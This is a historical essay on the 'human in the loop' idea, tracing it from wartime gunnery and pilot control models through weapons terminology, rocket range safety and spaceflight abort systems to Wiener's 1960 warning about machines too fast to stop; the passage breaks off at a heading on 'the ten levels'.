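# The human in the loop: its origin in aerospace and missile defence, its move into machine learning, and the Petrov incident of 1983

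## What the loop is, and four things a person can do in it

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated process can continue. Older texts use "man in the loop". The phrase appears in aircraft design, weapons policy, flight simulation, factory management and the training of artificial intelligence, and its meaning varies by field. Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2023) compared these uses in *The Human in the Loop in Automated Production Processes* and found that writers often use the term but almost never define it.

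"Human in the loop" has several meanings. Many readers now take it to mean a safeguard, a person who can keep a machine from making a grave mistake, but some of the other meanings have little to do with safety.

### The loop

A feedback loop is a circuit in which a system measures the result of its last action and uses the measurement to set the next one. In a heated room, for example, a thermometer (the sensor) reads 18 degrees. The thermostat (the controller) compares that with the 20 degrees set on its dial and switches on the boiler (the actuator). The room warms up (the effect), and the thermometer reads the new temperature. At 20 degrees the thermostat switches the boiler off. Engineers call this arrangement closed-loop. They call a heater on a timer open-loop, because it runs for its set time whatever the temperature of the room.

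In an aircraft that has to stay at 10,000 feet, the altimeter is the sensor and the autopilot is the controller. The autopilot compares the altimeter's reading with 10,000 feet and moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. The nose rises or falls, the aircraft climbs or descends, and the altimeter gives a new reading. If the pilot switches the autopilot off and flies by hand, the loop has the same structure, but the pilot is now the controller, reading the altimeter and moving the control column.

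An engineer can describe that person like any other component, as a control element with a delay and a gain. The delay is the time between the needle moving and the hand moving. The gain is the size of the correction for a given error. A pilot who climbs at 5 feet per minute for every foot of lost altitude will climb at 500 feet per minute when 100 feet low. The aircraft returns to 10,000 feet slowly if the gain is much lower, but if the gain is much higher and the pilot reacts slowly, it overshoots and starts to swing above and below that altitude.

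*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) gives control theory as the likely origin of the word "loop", which is shorthand there for "control loop".

Loops also sit inside other loops, so a description of somebody as "in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies which loop. Merat and colleagues describe driving this way. In the innermost loop, the driver corrects steering and speed from moment to moment. The next loop covers manoeuvres such as lane changes, which take seconds to minutes, and the one around that covers the choice of route, over minutes to hours. Similarly, a pilot who engages the autopilot leaves the innermost loop of flying but stays in the outer ones, still choosing the altitude and the destination.

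### Four roles

A pilot flying by hand is a working part of the loop. The pilot controls the aircraft rather than supervising a machine that does so, and if the pilot lets go, the altitude drifts.

A person can also give consent. The machine does its own sensing and works out what to do, then waits for the person's approval before acting. An officer has this role when a missile battery can't fire without their approval, and so does anyone who clicks "allow" before a program can delete a file.

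A person with a veto can stop the machine from acting, but it will go ahead unless they say no in time. The veto's usefulness therefore depends on how long they have to use it.

In the fourth role, a person teaches a learning program. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. In active learning, the program selects the examples whose labels would help it most, typically those it is least sure about, and a person labels only those. *Human In The Loop*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, names active learning as the branch of machine learning most closely tied to the phrase. The process is a real loop because the program predicts, a person labels, and the program adjusts and predicts again. The labels influence what the program does later, but the person who supplied them cannot stop the running filter from binning a particular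 message. According to *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024), developers typically treat people in this role as oracles that supply labels or as sources of expert knowledge, and the AI keeps control of the decision.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly sort the history into three lineages. In aviation the person prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises action, and in machine learning the person supplies training data. They argue that the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, now has all three roles. When the user clicks "approve" to let the agent run a command, the click gives consent, and the developer may also use it to train the next model. Their scheme differs from the four roles on aviation, because a pilot who prevents harm does a different job from one who simply closes the circuit.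 Which job the early engineers had in mind is a historical question.

A single text can mix up these roles. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) is an article on defence against very fast missiles. Cowen and Williams define a human in the loop as a user with complete control to start or stop the automation, which covers both consent and veto. A few pages later, without noting the change, they use the same phrase for experts who pick the better of two computer-generated strike plans so that a program can learn from their choices.

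### When the person does nothing

Consent and veto lead to the same result when the person is alert and answers in time, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the person doesn't answer, a system that needs consent does not act, while one subject to veto goes ahead.

Suppose a car has a radar that detects obstacles and a computer that can apply the brake. When the radar detects an obstacle, an alarm sounds. In a car built for consent, the computer then brakes only if the driver presses a button. In a car built for veto, it brakes unless the driver presses the button. If the driver is looking at the radio and presses nothing, the first car doesn't brake and the second does.

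| | The obstacle is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Consent (brakes only after a yes) | The car hits the obstacle | The car drives on, no harm done |
| Veto (brakes unless there is a no) | The car stops in time | The car brakes hard for nothing, and the car behind may hit it |

So if the driver doesn't respond, the consent system never brakes and the veto system brakes at every alarm. Which is safer depends on how often the alarm is right and how much harm each mistake does. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are true, *M* the harm from failing to brake for a real obstacle, and *F* the harm from braking for nothing. The average harm per alarm is then *p* × *M* under consent and (1 − *p*) × *F* under veto. If hitting a pedestrian is ten times as bad as a needless emergency stop (surely too low, but it keeps the arithmetic simple), veto is the better design whenever more than one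 alarm in eleven is true. For a missile, consent can be the better design, since firing in response to an attack that never happened may be the worst possible outcome.

Aviation researchers call the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, the pilots strongly preferred consent and most often gave control as their main reason. Their preference moved toward exception when time was short, the workload was high, or the task was not critical. The first two shifts are a little worrying, because a pilot who is too busy to approve an action is probably also too busy to notice one that needs a veto. Cowen and Williams recommend consent in all cases except those with almost no time, because it forces the operator to stay engaged.

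### In, on and out of the loop

The debate about weapons mostly uses a different set of terms, distinguished by their prepositions. The best-known definitions are in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, under an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without human input. In terms of the roles above, a person in the loop gives consent, a person on the loop holds a veto, and a person out of the loop can do neither.

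Human Rights Watch popularized this wording but did not invent it; its report notes that robotic weapons "are often divided" this way. Three years earlier, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (2009), a long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, had predicted that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions as machines carried them out. The army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, found a simpler and much older contrast in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli took all three modern definitions from Human Rights Watch, a sign of the report's reach.

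In the Air Force plan, the "loop" is the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The planners expected machines to complete that cycle in microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047, but they also wanted the people watching to be able to override the machines at any moment. These aims conflict, because nobody can veto a decision that is over in a microsecond, and the same tension runs through most later writing on the subject. A person could still call off the rest of the mission, which may be useful but is much less control than "override" suggests.

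Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its operator's supervision was so limited that the person was on the loop in name only. The Pentagon used different categories, and a Human Rights Watch (2013) briefing paper matched the organisation's terms to those in the Defense Department's 2012 directive on such weapons. The directive's term for a human-on-the-loop weapon is "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". Its broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers both supervised weapons and those with no supervisor.

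Researchers who study drivers define the same three terms differently. For Merat and colleagues, a driver is in the loop when physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, on the loop when monitoring without physical control, and out of the loop when not monitoring, even if the driver is steering. This definition depends on what the person is doing and paying attention to, whereas the weapons definition depends on what the person has the power to do. A supervisor who could stop a machine but has fallen asleep is on the loop by the weapons definition and out of the loop by the driving definition.

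"Out of the loop" can therefore describe either a process that needs no person's approval and that no person can stop in time, or a person who has lost track of what the machine is doing.

Even with the definitions fixed, a person's position depends on where the loop is drawn. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it detects something ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. The same problem arises with weapons. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop, though most people would say that an officer who sends out an autonomous aircraft has some place in the process.

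### Missile warning

Early warning is the network of satellites, radars and command posts that detects and reports missile launches. A satellite with infrared sensors can detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it climbs above the horizon, but they work on a different physical principle and so provide a separate check. Officers at the satellite and radar stations judge whether a signal is real and pass their assessment to a central command post, where others compare the reports and inform the political leaders who can order a response. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less if a submarine fires it from close by. Detection, checking, reporting and the transmission of any order all use up some of that time, so the leaders may have only a few minutes to decide.

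Launch on warning is a policy of firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. It appeals to military planners because missiles still in their silos might not survive a first strike. But because leaders act before an explosion confirms the attack, a faulty sensor can start a war unless somebody in the chain recognises the error.

### The usual origin story

This is the setting for the story people most often tell about the phrase. In Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen describe "in the loop" as an engineering term that originally required a human "who could halt systems". Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming nuclear missiles to be a false alarm. They give Petrov 30 minutes to decide, but that is roughly a missile's whole flight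 time, and one officer would have had only part of it. *On the Loop*, a piece in the trade magazine Gear Technology, has the sentence about engineering almost word for word. In a fuller version of the story, the idea began in aerospace and missile defence, and people in machine learning supposedly adopted it in the 1990s.

That makes three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

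One claim is that the phrase began as a safety idea in aerospace and missile defence. This is true only if the engineers who first wrote of a man in the loop meant someone who could stop the machine, not just a pilot or gunner whose eyes and hands were part of the control loop.

Another claim is that machine learning took the idea from those fields in the 1990s. Researchers who needed people to label data may have borrowed the safety idea, or they may have come up with the same words independently. Fröhlich and colleagues list machine learning as a separate use of the term, alongside simulation and data analysis, and say only that the term "presumably" first appeared in human factors and control engineering.

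The last claim is that Petrov's case shows a human in the loop doing what the term describes. Whether it does depends on Petrov's position in the Soviet warning chain. The process may have needed his approval to continue, or it may have continued unless he objected. Or his job may have been to report to other people, who would then decide.

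## The pilot and the gunner as parts of a control circuit, 1940s to 1960s

Many of the first people engineers studied as part of a control loop were gunners. By the Second World War some guns were too heavy to swing quickly by hand, so the gunner turned a handle and a motor moved the gun. The gunner then checked the sight and turned the handle again to correct any remaining error. Bekey (1969), in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, a tutorial for designers, traces research on "tracking", the skill of keeping a sight on a moving target, to wartime work on tank turrets and anti-aircraft fire. Bissell, in a history of automatic control, names the need for high-performance gun control as one of the main drivers of the general theory of feedback.

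At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on predicting a bomber's path. A shell takes many seconds to reach a bomber, so the gun has to point at where the bomber will be. They treated the enemy pilot and the aircraft as one source of signals, whose past movements gave some statistical guide to the next ones. Their predictor never went into service, but Wiener took from it the idea that the same mathematics could describe feedback in people and in machines, which became the theme of his book *Cybernetics* (1948).

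Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, asked what kind of component the gunner was. His answer appeared in two papers after his death in 1945: the gunner is a servo that works in steps, making a correction, then waiting about half a second before making the next. (A servo is a device that keeps moving something until the error is gone.)

The electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured the gunner's response directly and published the results in 1947. According to McRuer and Krendel's *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), he pioneered such measurements and hoped to find an "approximately linear" relation between error and hand movement, because engineers already knew how to design linear servos. He found that, to a useful approximation, the speed of the handle depended on the size of the error and how fast the error was changing, after a delay that he attributed to the nerves.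 The rest of the movement was jerky and partly haphazard. Engineers still split the human response into a linear part, the "describing function", and a leftover, the "remnant". Tustin also showed that the delay alone limits accuracy, however good the gunner is otherwise.

Designers could do little about the delay, but they could make the task easier. Birmingham and Taylor, of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, made this a rule in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954). They had evidence that people respond more precisely and consistently when the task is simple, at least for short periods. They argued that the machinery should therefore do everything complicated and leave the person to act "only as a simple amplifier", a device that only makes a signal larger.

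Suppose a target crosses the sky at a steady speed. If the handle sets the gun's position, the gunner has to keep turning it at exactly the right rate. If the handle sets the gun's speed instead, the gunner can hold it still once the gun's speed matches the target's, because the motor does the adding-up (integration) that the gunner's arm did before. Birmingham and Taylor called this kind of relief "unburdening". A related technique, "quickening", changes the display so that the needle shows the error plus a term for how fast the error is changing. The needle then starts to swing back before the gun or the submarine has finished responding, which makes the operator less likely to overshoot.

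Bekey argues that people can do more in a control circuit than amplify a signal. They also pick out faint signals from noise, adapt when the equipment changes, and notice rare events for which nobody has written a program. The psychologist Paul Fitts had compared the strengths of people and machines in a similar way in 1951. Bekey acknowledges that a designer who needs only an amplifier can buy one, and in many systems designers had already done so. He adds that a person may also react "with his usual cussedness".

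### Pilot and aircraft as one element

Pilots seemed harder to describe than gunners. McRuer and Krendel quote a British report of 1930 in which W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan judged a mathematical treatment of piloted flight "almost impossible". Crowley and Skan pointed out that a pilot who follows one law in one aircraft will adopt a different law in the next.

Researchers got around this problem by describing the pilot and the aircraft together. The pilot compensates for the aircraft's peculiarities, so the two together may behave much the same whatever the aircraft. Duane McRuer and three colleagues published the main measurements in a U.S. Air Force report in July 1965, and McRuer and Krendel later explained the idea through a set of simple trials.

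In those trials a professional instructor pilot watched an error on a screen and tried to hold it at zero with a small, stiff stick held between thumb and forefinger. A computer kept disturbing the target in a way that looked random. The experimenters then changed what the stick did, and compared the stick's movement with the error the pilot had seen.

| What the stick sets | A vehicle like this | What the stick movement resembled | Delay |
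|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of turn | A car's heading | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Rate of turn, with some sluggishness | Roll in an ordinary aircraft | The error plus its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| Acceleration | A spacecraft's angle, with no damping | The error's rate of change | 0.43 s |
| Rate, in a vehicle that drifts off by itself | An aircraft that tends to spiral | The error itself | 0.07 s |
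| Position | An aircraft whose stick commands an angle | The running total of the error | 0.18 s |

The exact numbers don't deserve much weight, because the last row comes from a different and fairly untrained person, and the experimenters estimated the delays by sliding one trace over another until the two matched. The more interesting result is how the pilot's task changes with what the stick controls. When the stick sets a rate, the vehicle adds up the stick's input over time, and the pilot only has to multiply the error by some factor. When the stick sets an acceleration, the vehicle adds up the input twice, and the pilot cancels one of these summations by responding to the error's rate of change. When the stick sets a position, the vehicle does no adding up, so the pilot has to add up the error over time.

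In each of these cases, the person and vehicle together integrate the error once, though for the vehicle that drifts off by itself this holds only for fairly fast movements. In the crossover model, the rate at which the angle changes now equals ω_c times the error *T* seconds ago. Here *T* is the person's effective delay, and ω_c is the crossover frequency, which measures how strongly the pair corrects an error. With ω_c = 3, a ten-degree error produces a correction of 30 degrees per second.

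Engineers usually write the model for a smooth back-and-forth wobble of frequency ω:

person × vehicle = ω_c e^(−jωT) / (jω)

The frequency ω is in radians per second, and a full cycle is 2π radians, or 360 degrees. Dividing by jω represents the adding-up, which shrinks fast wobbles more than slow ones and sets every wobble back by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. The term e^(−jωT) represents the delay, which sets the wobble back by a further ωT radians without changing its size. Multiplying by ω_c makes the output ω_c/ω times as large as the error, so the two are equal in size when ω = ω_c. The name comes from this crossing point. Below it the pair follows the target closely, and above it the feedback has little effect.

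### Why a late correction can make things worse

A correction works because it opposes the error. If it arrives half a cycle late, the error has changed sign in the meantime, and the "correction" pushes the same way as the error. If it is also at least as large as the error, the wobble keeps itself going. Engineers therefore look at the crossover frequency, where output and error are the same size, and ask how far the total lag falls short of half a cycle. They call this distance the phase margin. Here the adding-up uses 90 of the 180 degrees and the delay uses ω_c*T*, so

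phase margin = 90° − ω_c*T* (with ω_c*T* converted to degrees).

A delay of 0.3 seconds is reasonable for a pilot, since *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (Smith, 1967) gives 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the reaction and usually another 0.1 for the muscles. With this delay and ω_c = 3 radians per second, ω_c*T* is 0.9 radians, about 52 degrees, and the margin is about 38 degrees. The margin falls to zero when ω_c*T* reaches 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, which happens at ω_c = 1.57 / 0.3, or about 5.2 radians per second. The aircraft then rocks with a period of 1.2 seconds, four times the pilot's delay.

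For example, a gust tips an aircraft's wings by 10 degrees. The stick sets the rate of roll, and the pilot takes 0.3 seconds to respond. The pilot then rolls back at 30 degrees per second, so 0.6 seconds after the gust only 1 degree of tilt is left. But the pilot is still responding to the errors of the previous 0.3 seconds, most of them large, so the wings pass level and tip about 4 degrees the other way. The next swing reaches about 1.5 degrees, and the motion dies out.

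If the pilot reacts twice as strongly, with ω_c = 6, the first swing carries the wings 13 degrees past level, further than the gust tipped them. The next reaches nearly 16 degrees on the original side, and each swing after that is larger. The swings grow because the pilot, though paying attention, is always pushing against the tilt as it was 0.3 seconds earlier, and the tilt has changed since then.

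Pilots call this a pilot-induced oscillation. Bekey describes a pilot whose every attempt to check the motion makes it larger, and notes that in some cases the pilot can stop the oscillation by letting go of the controls and allowing the air to damp it. Bekey writes that a person destabilises a control system "by his very presence" and has to compensate for that. The pilot in the opening example climbed at 5 feet per minute for each foot of lost altitude. That gain gives a crossover frequency of about 0.08 radians per second, so the pilot risked this oscillation only if the delay reached about 19 seconds.

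A pilot who reacts gently follows the target badly. For targets that move slowly compared with the crossover frequency, McRuer and Krendel give the rule of thumb that the average squared error, as a fraction of the average squared movement of the target, is about one third of (ω_i/ω_c)², where ω_i is the highest frequency in the target's movement. If ω_i is 1 and ω_c is 3, the typical error is about 19% of the typical movement. Raising ω_c to 4.5 cuts the error to about 13%, but it also reduces the phase margin from 38 degrees to about 13. A good pilot therefore compromises between accuracy and stability, and good design makes this easier.

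The model describes only a practised person giving full attention to one task with an unpredictable target, and people do much better when they can anticipate. It covers the typical response and leaves out the remnant. Two aircraft with similar tracking errors can also get very different ratings from their pilots, since one may demand far more effort. Still, McRuer and Krendel thought the model was the only result in the field with "any pretensions to general applicability".

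### "Man in the loop" at NASA

The engineers now had a precise account of what a person does in a loop, and by the mid-1960s they had a phrase for this role too. The oldest trace of the phrase found is in the 1965 NASA review that DiNapoli cites. The oldest source found with the exact words "man in the loop" is Smith's *Man in the Loop* of July 1967, one of sixteen volumes on the control of space vehicles that the aerospace company General Dynamics prepared for NASA. Smith does not define the phrase, so engineers had probably been using it for some time, and an older example may well turn up.

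The everyday idiom, in which keeping somebody "in the loop" means keeping them informed, seems to be newer. The dictionary entry *in the loop* dates it to the 1970s. One contributor to *in the loop*, a discussion on the website of the language radio programme A Way with Words, doubted that people in aviation had ever commonly talked of keeping the pilot in the loop. Smith's title suggests that such talk was common enough among control engineers.

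Smith writes that the pilot of an early aircraft both steered and stabilised it, and that the system was "unstable without man in the loop". Here the phrase means that the circuit doesn't work without the person. Autopilots later took over the stabilising, and the pilot's main job moved towards managing the system. Engineers had built missiles without any person in the circuit, but Smith reports that designers were having them "de-automated" now that people were to ride on them. The difficult question for every crewed vehicle was "How much should man participate?"

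Smith uses the methods of the tracking laboratories. The analyst writes a mathematical model of the pilot, with a gain, a delay and terms for how a person adapts, and checks on paper that the rocket remains stable with this model in the control circuit. Test pilots then fly each phase many times in a simulator and grade it on the Cooper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for motions that might be too violent for the pilot to escape. The designers adjust the instruments and the stabilising equipment until the grade is 3 or better.

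The second step was called man-in-the-loop simulation. Bekey uses the term for simulation in which a person and equipment act on each other, as opposed to a test of how well somebody tolerates heat or acceleration. The simulation has to run in real time because a person is part of it, and the experimenters have to repeat each trial because nobody flies an approach exactly the same way twice.

The practice predates the term "human in the loop." Sadoff (1958), in *The Effects of Longitudinal Control-System Dynamics on Pilot Opinion and Response Characteristics*, used a ground simulator alongside flight tests. Belsley (1963), in *Man-Machine System Simulation for Flight Vehicles*, insisted that the simulator use "man himself as the controlling element" instead of an equation.

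One of Belsley's examples required little equipment. To find out how slowly pilots would be willing to approach an aircraft carrier, researchers gave three test pilots a stick, a throttle, an airspeed meter, a line on an oscilloscope that rose and fell with altitude, and a buzzer that warned of a stall. For four aircraft configurations, the average speeds the pilots chose were within 3 knots of those from real flights. The method worked only where the pilot's ability to control altitude limited the speed, so it could not detect other limits, such as a poor view from the cockpit.

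In this work, "in the loop" means that a living pilot, rather than a formula for one, is part of the control circuit. The pilot also evaluates the aircraft, and that opinion is the result of the experiment.

### Interrupting the automatic control

The gunner, the pilot at the oscilloscope and the person modelled as a component with a 0.3-second delay all keep a process going, and none of them needs to be able to stop it. Designers judged them by error and stability.

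Smith's volume does contain an idea closer to the modern one. By convention, a pilot on board commands the vehicle, so Smith concludes that the pilot needs adequate means to "interrupt or alter any automatic control function". NASA's astronauts already had manual overrides in the Mercury capsule. Smith then describes two roles for the pilot of a rocket. In the first, the pilot replaces the automatic controller and flies by hand. Smith considers a pilot's ability to keep a rocket stable this way "marginal at best", though perhaps good enough in an emergency. In the second, the rocket flies itself, and the pilot watches and can step in, for instance to take over for a part that has failed. Smith calls both roles "man in the loop", though writers on weapons would now call the second pilot a human *on* the loop.

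A pilot who takes over from an automatic system needs time to adapt to an unfamiliar circuit. Bekey says that a jet pilot can change strategy within two to five seconds of a failure in the stabilising equipment. Smith puts the delay at as much as 15 to 30 seconds, which could be far too long in an emergency. The pilot therefore has to follow the loop actively all the time, preferably by making the same control movements in parallel with the automatic system. Smith argues on safety grounds that a pilot who must do that "may as well be made an essential part of the loop", even when the automatic system could have done the job efficiently by itself.

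To a control engineer, a pilot who "interrupted" the automatic control took over from it. A rocket halfway through its climb cannot stop safely, so a pilot who switches off the automatic control has to fly the rocket. The series covered aborting a flight in a separate volume. Smith allowed the pilot to give some commands, such as dropping a spent stage, and if the rocket waits for that command, the arrangement resembles consent. But the pilot was given such jobs because automatic equipment would do them badly or cost too much. Smith left the pilot's exact role to be decided by the details of the mission and studies of cost-effectiveness.

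## The person who can override or stop the machine

A person can have authority over an automatic system without being a working part of it. Psychologists considered this arrangement in 1951, when American officials were planning a new air traffic control system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) described four possible designs: a fully automatic system, an automatic system monitored by a person, a system in which people performed certain critical functions, and one in which people did most of the work with better displays and computers. To help planners choose, Fitts and nine other psychologists listed what people and machines each did better.

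They concluded that people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts years later, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. The psychologists added that nobody could foresee what machines might do later.

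The psychologists based their case for human judgement on events that nobody had planned for. A machine is limited to the kinds of solution its designer built in, whereas an experienced controller facing an unfamiliar emergency can draw on similar cases, including some he has only heard about. The psychologists also pointed to disasters in which automatic telephone exchanges had broken down under the load. Informed people believed that human operators would have got at least some calls through, though Fitts called it "highly problematical" to generalise from this.

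Fitts considered watching a machine do routine work and taking over in an emergency one of the worst possible jobs for somebody who has to stay alert, because people with little to do become bored and sometimes fall asleep. A monitor who takes over also needs to know what the traffic was doing just before the emergency, and even an attentive person is slow to respond. In one experiment, pilots sat blindfolded until they had lost their bearings, then had to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls when they looked at the instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they looked at the ground.

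Fitts therefore proposed that machines should monitor people instead. Equipment could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with people moving the traffic and automatic devices guarding against collisions. In *The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society*, a collection of memoirs edited by Stuster (2006), the psychologist Stanley Roscoe calls this a "once radical notion" that has become a cornerstone of design.

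De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a good approximation but collect many objections to it. One is that handing a task to a computer changes what the person is good and bad at, so the list's two columns don't stay fixed. In an example from Fitts's own report, a person is kept for their judgement, but long idle waiting impairs it. Bainbridge (1983) later made this kind of problem famous as one of the "ironies" of automation.

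### Range safety

Rocket ranges give one person an unusually direct power to stop a machine. A range safety officer watches displays that show where a rocket would land if its engines quit at that moment. If that point strays towards a town or a shipping lane, the officer can send radio commands that shut down the engines and set off explosives on the tanks. This power is a veto, because the rocket keeps flying unless the officer acts. The officer does not steer the rocket, and is responsible for the people below rather than for the success of the mission.

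The person who can stop the machine may have very little time to act. In July 1962 the rocket carrying Mariner 1, a probe meant for Venus, veered off course, and the officer destroyed it 293 seconds after launch. Six seconds later the upper stage would have separated, and the destruct command would no longer have worked.

A crew on board makes the decision harder. Engineers on Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, added a three-second delay between engine shutdown and explosion on its Redstone rockets, so that a small escape rocket could pull the capsule clear. In April 1961 an uncrewed Mercury-Atlas climbed straight up instead of turning out over the ocean. The officer destroyed it after about 40 seconds, and the capsule escaped. Since 2017 some American rockets have carried a computer that does the officer's job.

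### Abort and override in crewed flight

The people on board wanted authority too. In *Digital Apollo*, Mindell describes a long dispute over whether the person in a spacecraft should be an "airman", who flies it, or a "chauffeur", who mostly guides it.

The X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber released at high altitude, relied on its pilot. On a high flight, the pilot shut the engine down by hand after about 80 seconds, and a one-second error changed the peak altitude by thousands of feet. Supporters of the project credited the pilots with its high success rate.

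Mercury left much less to the pilot. Automatic equipment sequenced all the spacecraft's important operations, according to Ganssle, a writer on embedded computers. NASA's engineers argued at length over whether the astronaut should be "in the loop" or "out of the loop" for particular tasks. Most of them had come from aircraft research and wanted the astronaut to be as active as possible. In that argument, being in the loop meant doing the task, which was separate from having the power to stop the flight.

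A Mercury astronaut had an abort handle, and controllers on the ground could send an abort command by radio. But a failing rocket could explode before anybody reacted, so sensors on the rocket could also trigger the escape automatically. Automatic sequences could go wrong as well. In November 1960 the engine of an uncrewed Mercury-Redstone shut down when the rocket had risen about four inches, and the rocket settled back on the pad. The capsule's equipment responded as if powered flight had ended normally and fired off the escape tower, leaving the capsule behind.

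Soviet engineers trusted the pilot even less, and some considered the cosmonaut a weak link in the control system. When Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in 1961, a combination lock blocked the manual controls. To override the automatic system, he would have had to open a sealed envelope and enter the code inside.

NASA's two-seat Gemini capsule relied more on the crew. In December 1965 the engines of Gemini 6 shut down less than two seconds after ignition, but the mission clock had started as if the rocket had left the ground. A rocket that lost its engines after liftoff would fall back and explode, so the rules called for the crew to eject. The commander, Walter Schirra, did not pull the ejection ring because he had felt no movement through his seat, which was evidence independent of the clock. He was right that the rocket was still on the pad, and the crew flew it three days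 later.

Piloting skill did not carry over to every part of spaceflight. HuffPost's *Peculiar Books Reviewed* recounts that on Gemini 4, James McDivitt tried to fly by eye to a spent rocket stage and failed. Speeding up towards an object ahead in orbit lifts a spacecraft into a higher, slower orbit, so it falls behind.

Apollo divided the authority to abort between machine and crew according to the phase of flight. For roughly the first two minutes of a launch, sensors could trigger an abort automatically, for instance if two engines failed. The crew then switched off the automatic system, and after that the commander would have had to turn a handle to abort. During the descent to the moon, the crew could abort the landing by pressing a button.

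During the Apollo 11 descent, the guidance computer raised an alarm that nearly led to an abort. Mission Control took almost half a minute to tell the crew to carry on. Neil Armstrong later switched off the automatic mode and landed with his hand on the stick, and according to Mindell the commanders of all six landings did the same. This proves that they could take over and wanted to, but not that the automatic landings would have failed. Armstrong still relied on the computer, which read the movements of the stick and fired the thrusters.

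### Wiener's argument about machines too fast to stop

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician behind the wartime gun predictor, doubted that an override would always be enough. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he argued against the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it.

Machines often work faster than people can follow. Wiener allowed that people may eventually understand everything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it has finished. By then it may be too late to intervene, as when a driver sees a wall too late to brake. Machines that learn are even harder to follow. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a draughts program could beat its programmer, so the programmer no longer clearly understood how it chose its moves.

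An off switch helps only someone who knows when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't feel the position of the limbs and so can't stand up. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could presumably have cut the power at any time during those months, but didn't know this was necessary. Wiener's argument therefore also applies to machines slow enough for a person to stop, if nobody sees what they are doing.

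He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such machines could not learn from real nuclear wars, so they would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points.

Wiener concluded that when people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain that the goal they give it is the one they want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". This moves the human decision to before the machine starts. The condition is also hard to meet. In the war game, for example, the officers who wrote the rules would have believed that they had described victory.

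Another option is to make the machine wait for a person, but this slows it down, and speed is often the reason for building it.

### Supervisory control

Distance can also make a person too slow. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel between the Earth and the moon, so an operator on Earth sees a robot hand on the moon losing its grip more than a second late, and the command to tighten the grip takes more than another second to arrive. The National Academies trace this problem to 1967 work by William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, which found that a remote hand needed quicker reactions than a distant operator could provide.

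Sheridan's solution was supervisory control. A computer beside the remote hand runs the fast control loop, and the person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when necessary. A document from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society lists the supervisor's work as planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems and intervening, and learning from experience.

In the late 1970s T. L. Brooks, at MIT, built a manipulator of this kind called SUPERMAN. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator gave the computer a short program. The arm gripped the nut, rotated it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned it again, repeating this until the nut came free.

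The operator could stop the arm or take control of it. A stop button froze the arm until the operator gave another signal. Pulling on the control stick took over at once, but the stick and the remote arm could be in different positions, and the system had to remove that mismatch before the operator could steer. Stopping was simpler than taking over, and it was safe because an arm holding a nut can stay where it is, unlike a rocket during its climb.

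### The ten levels

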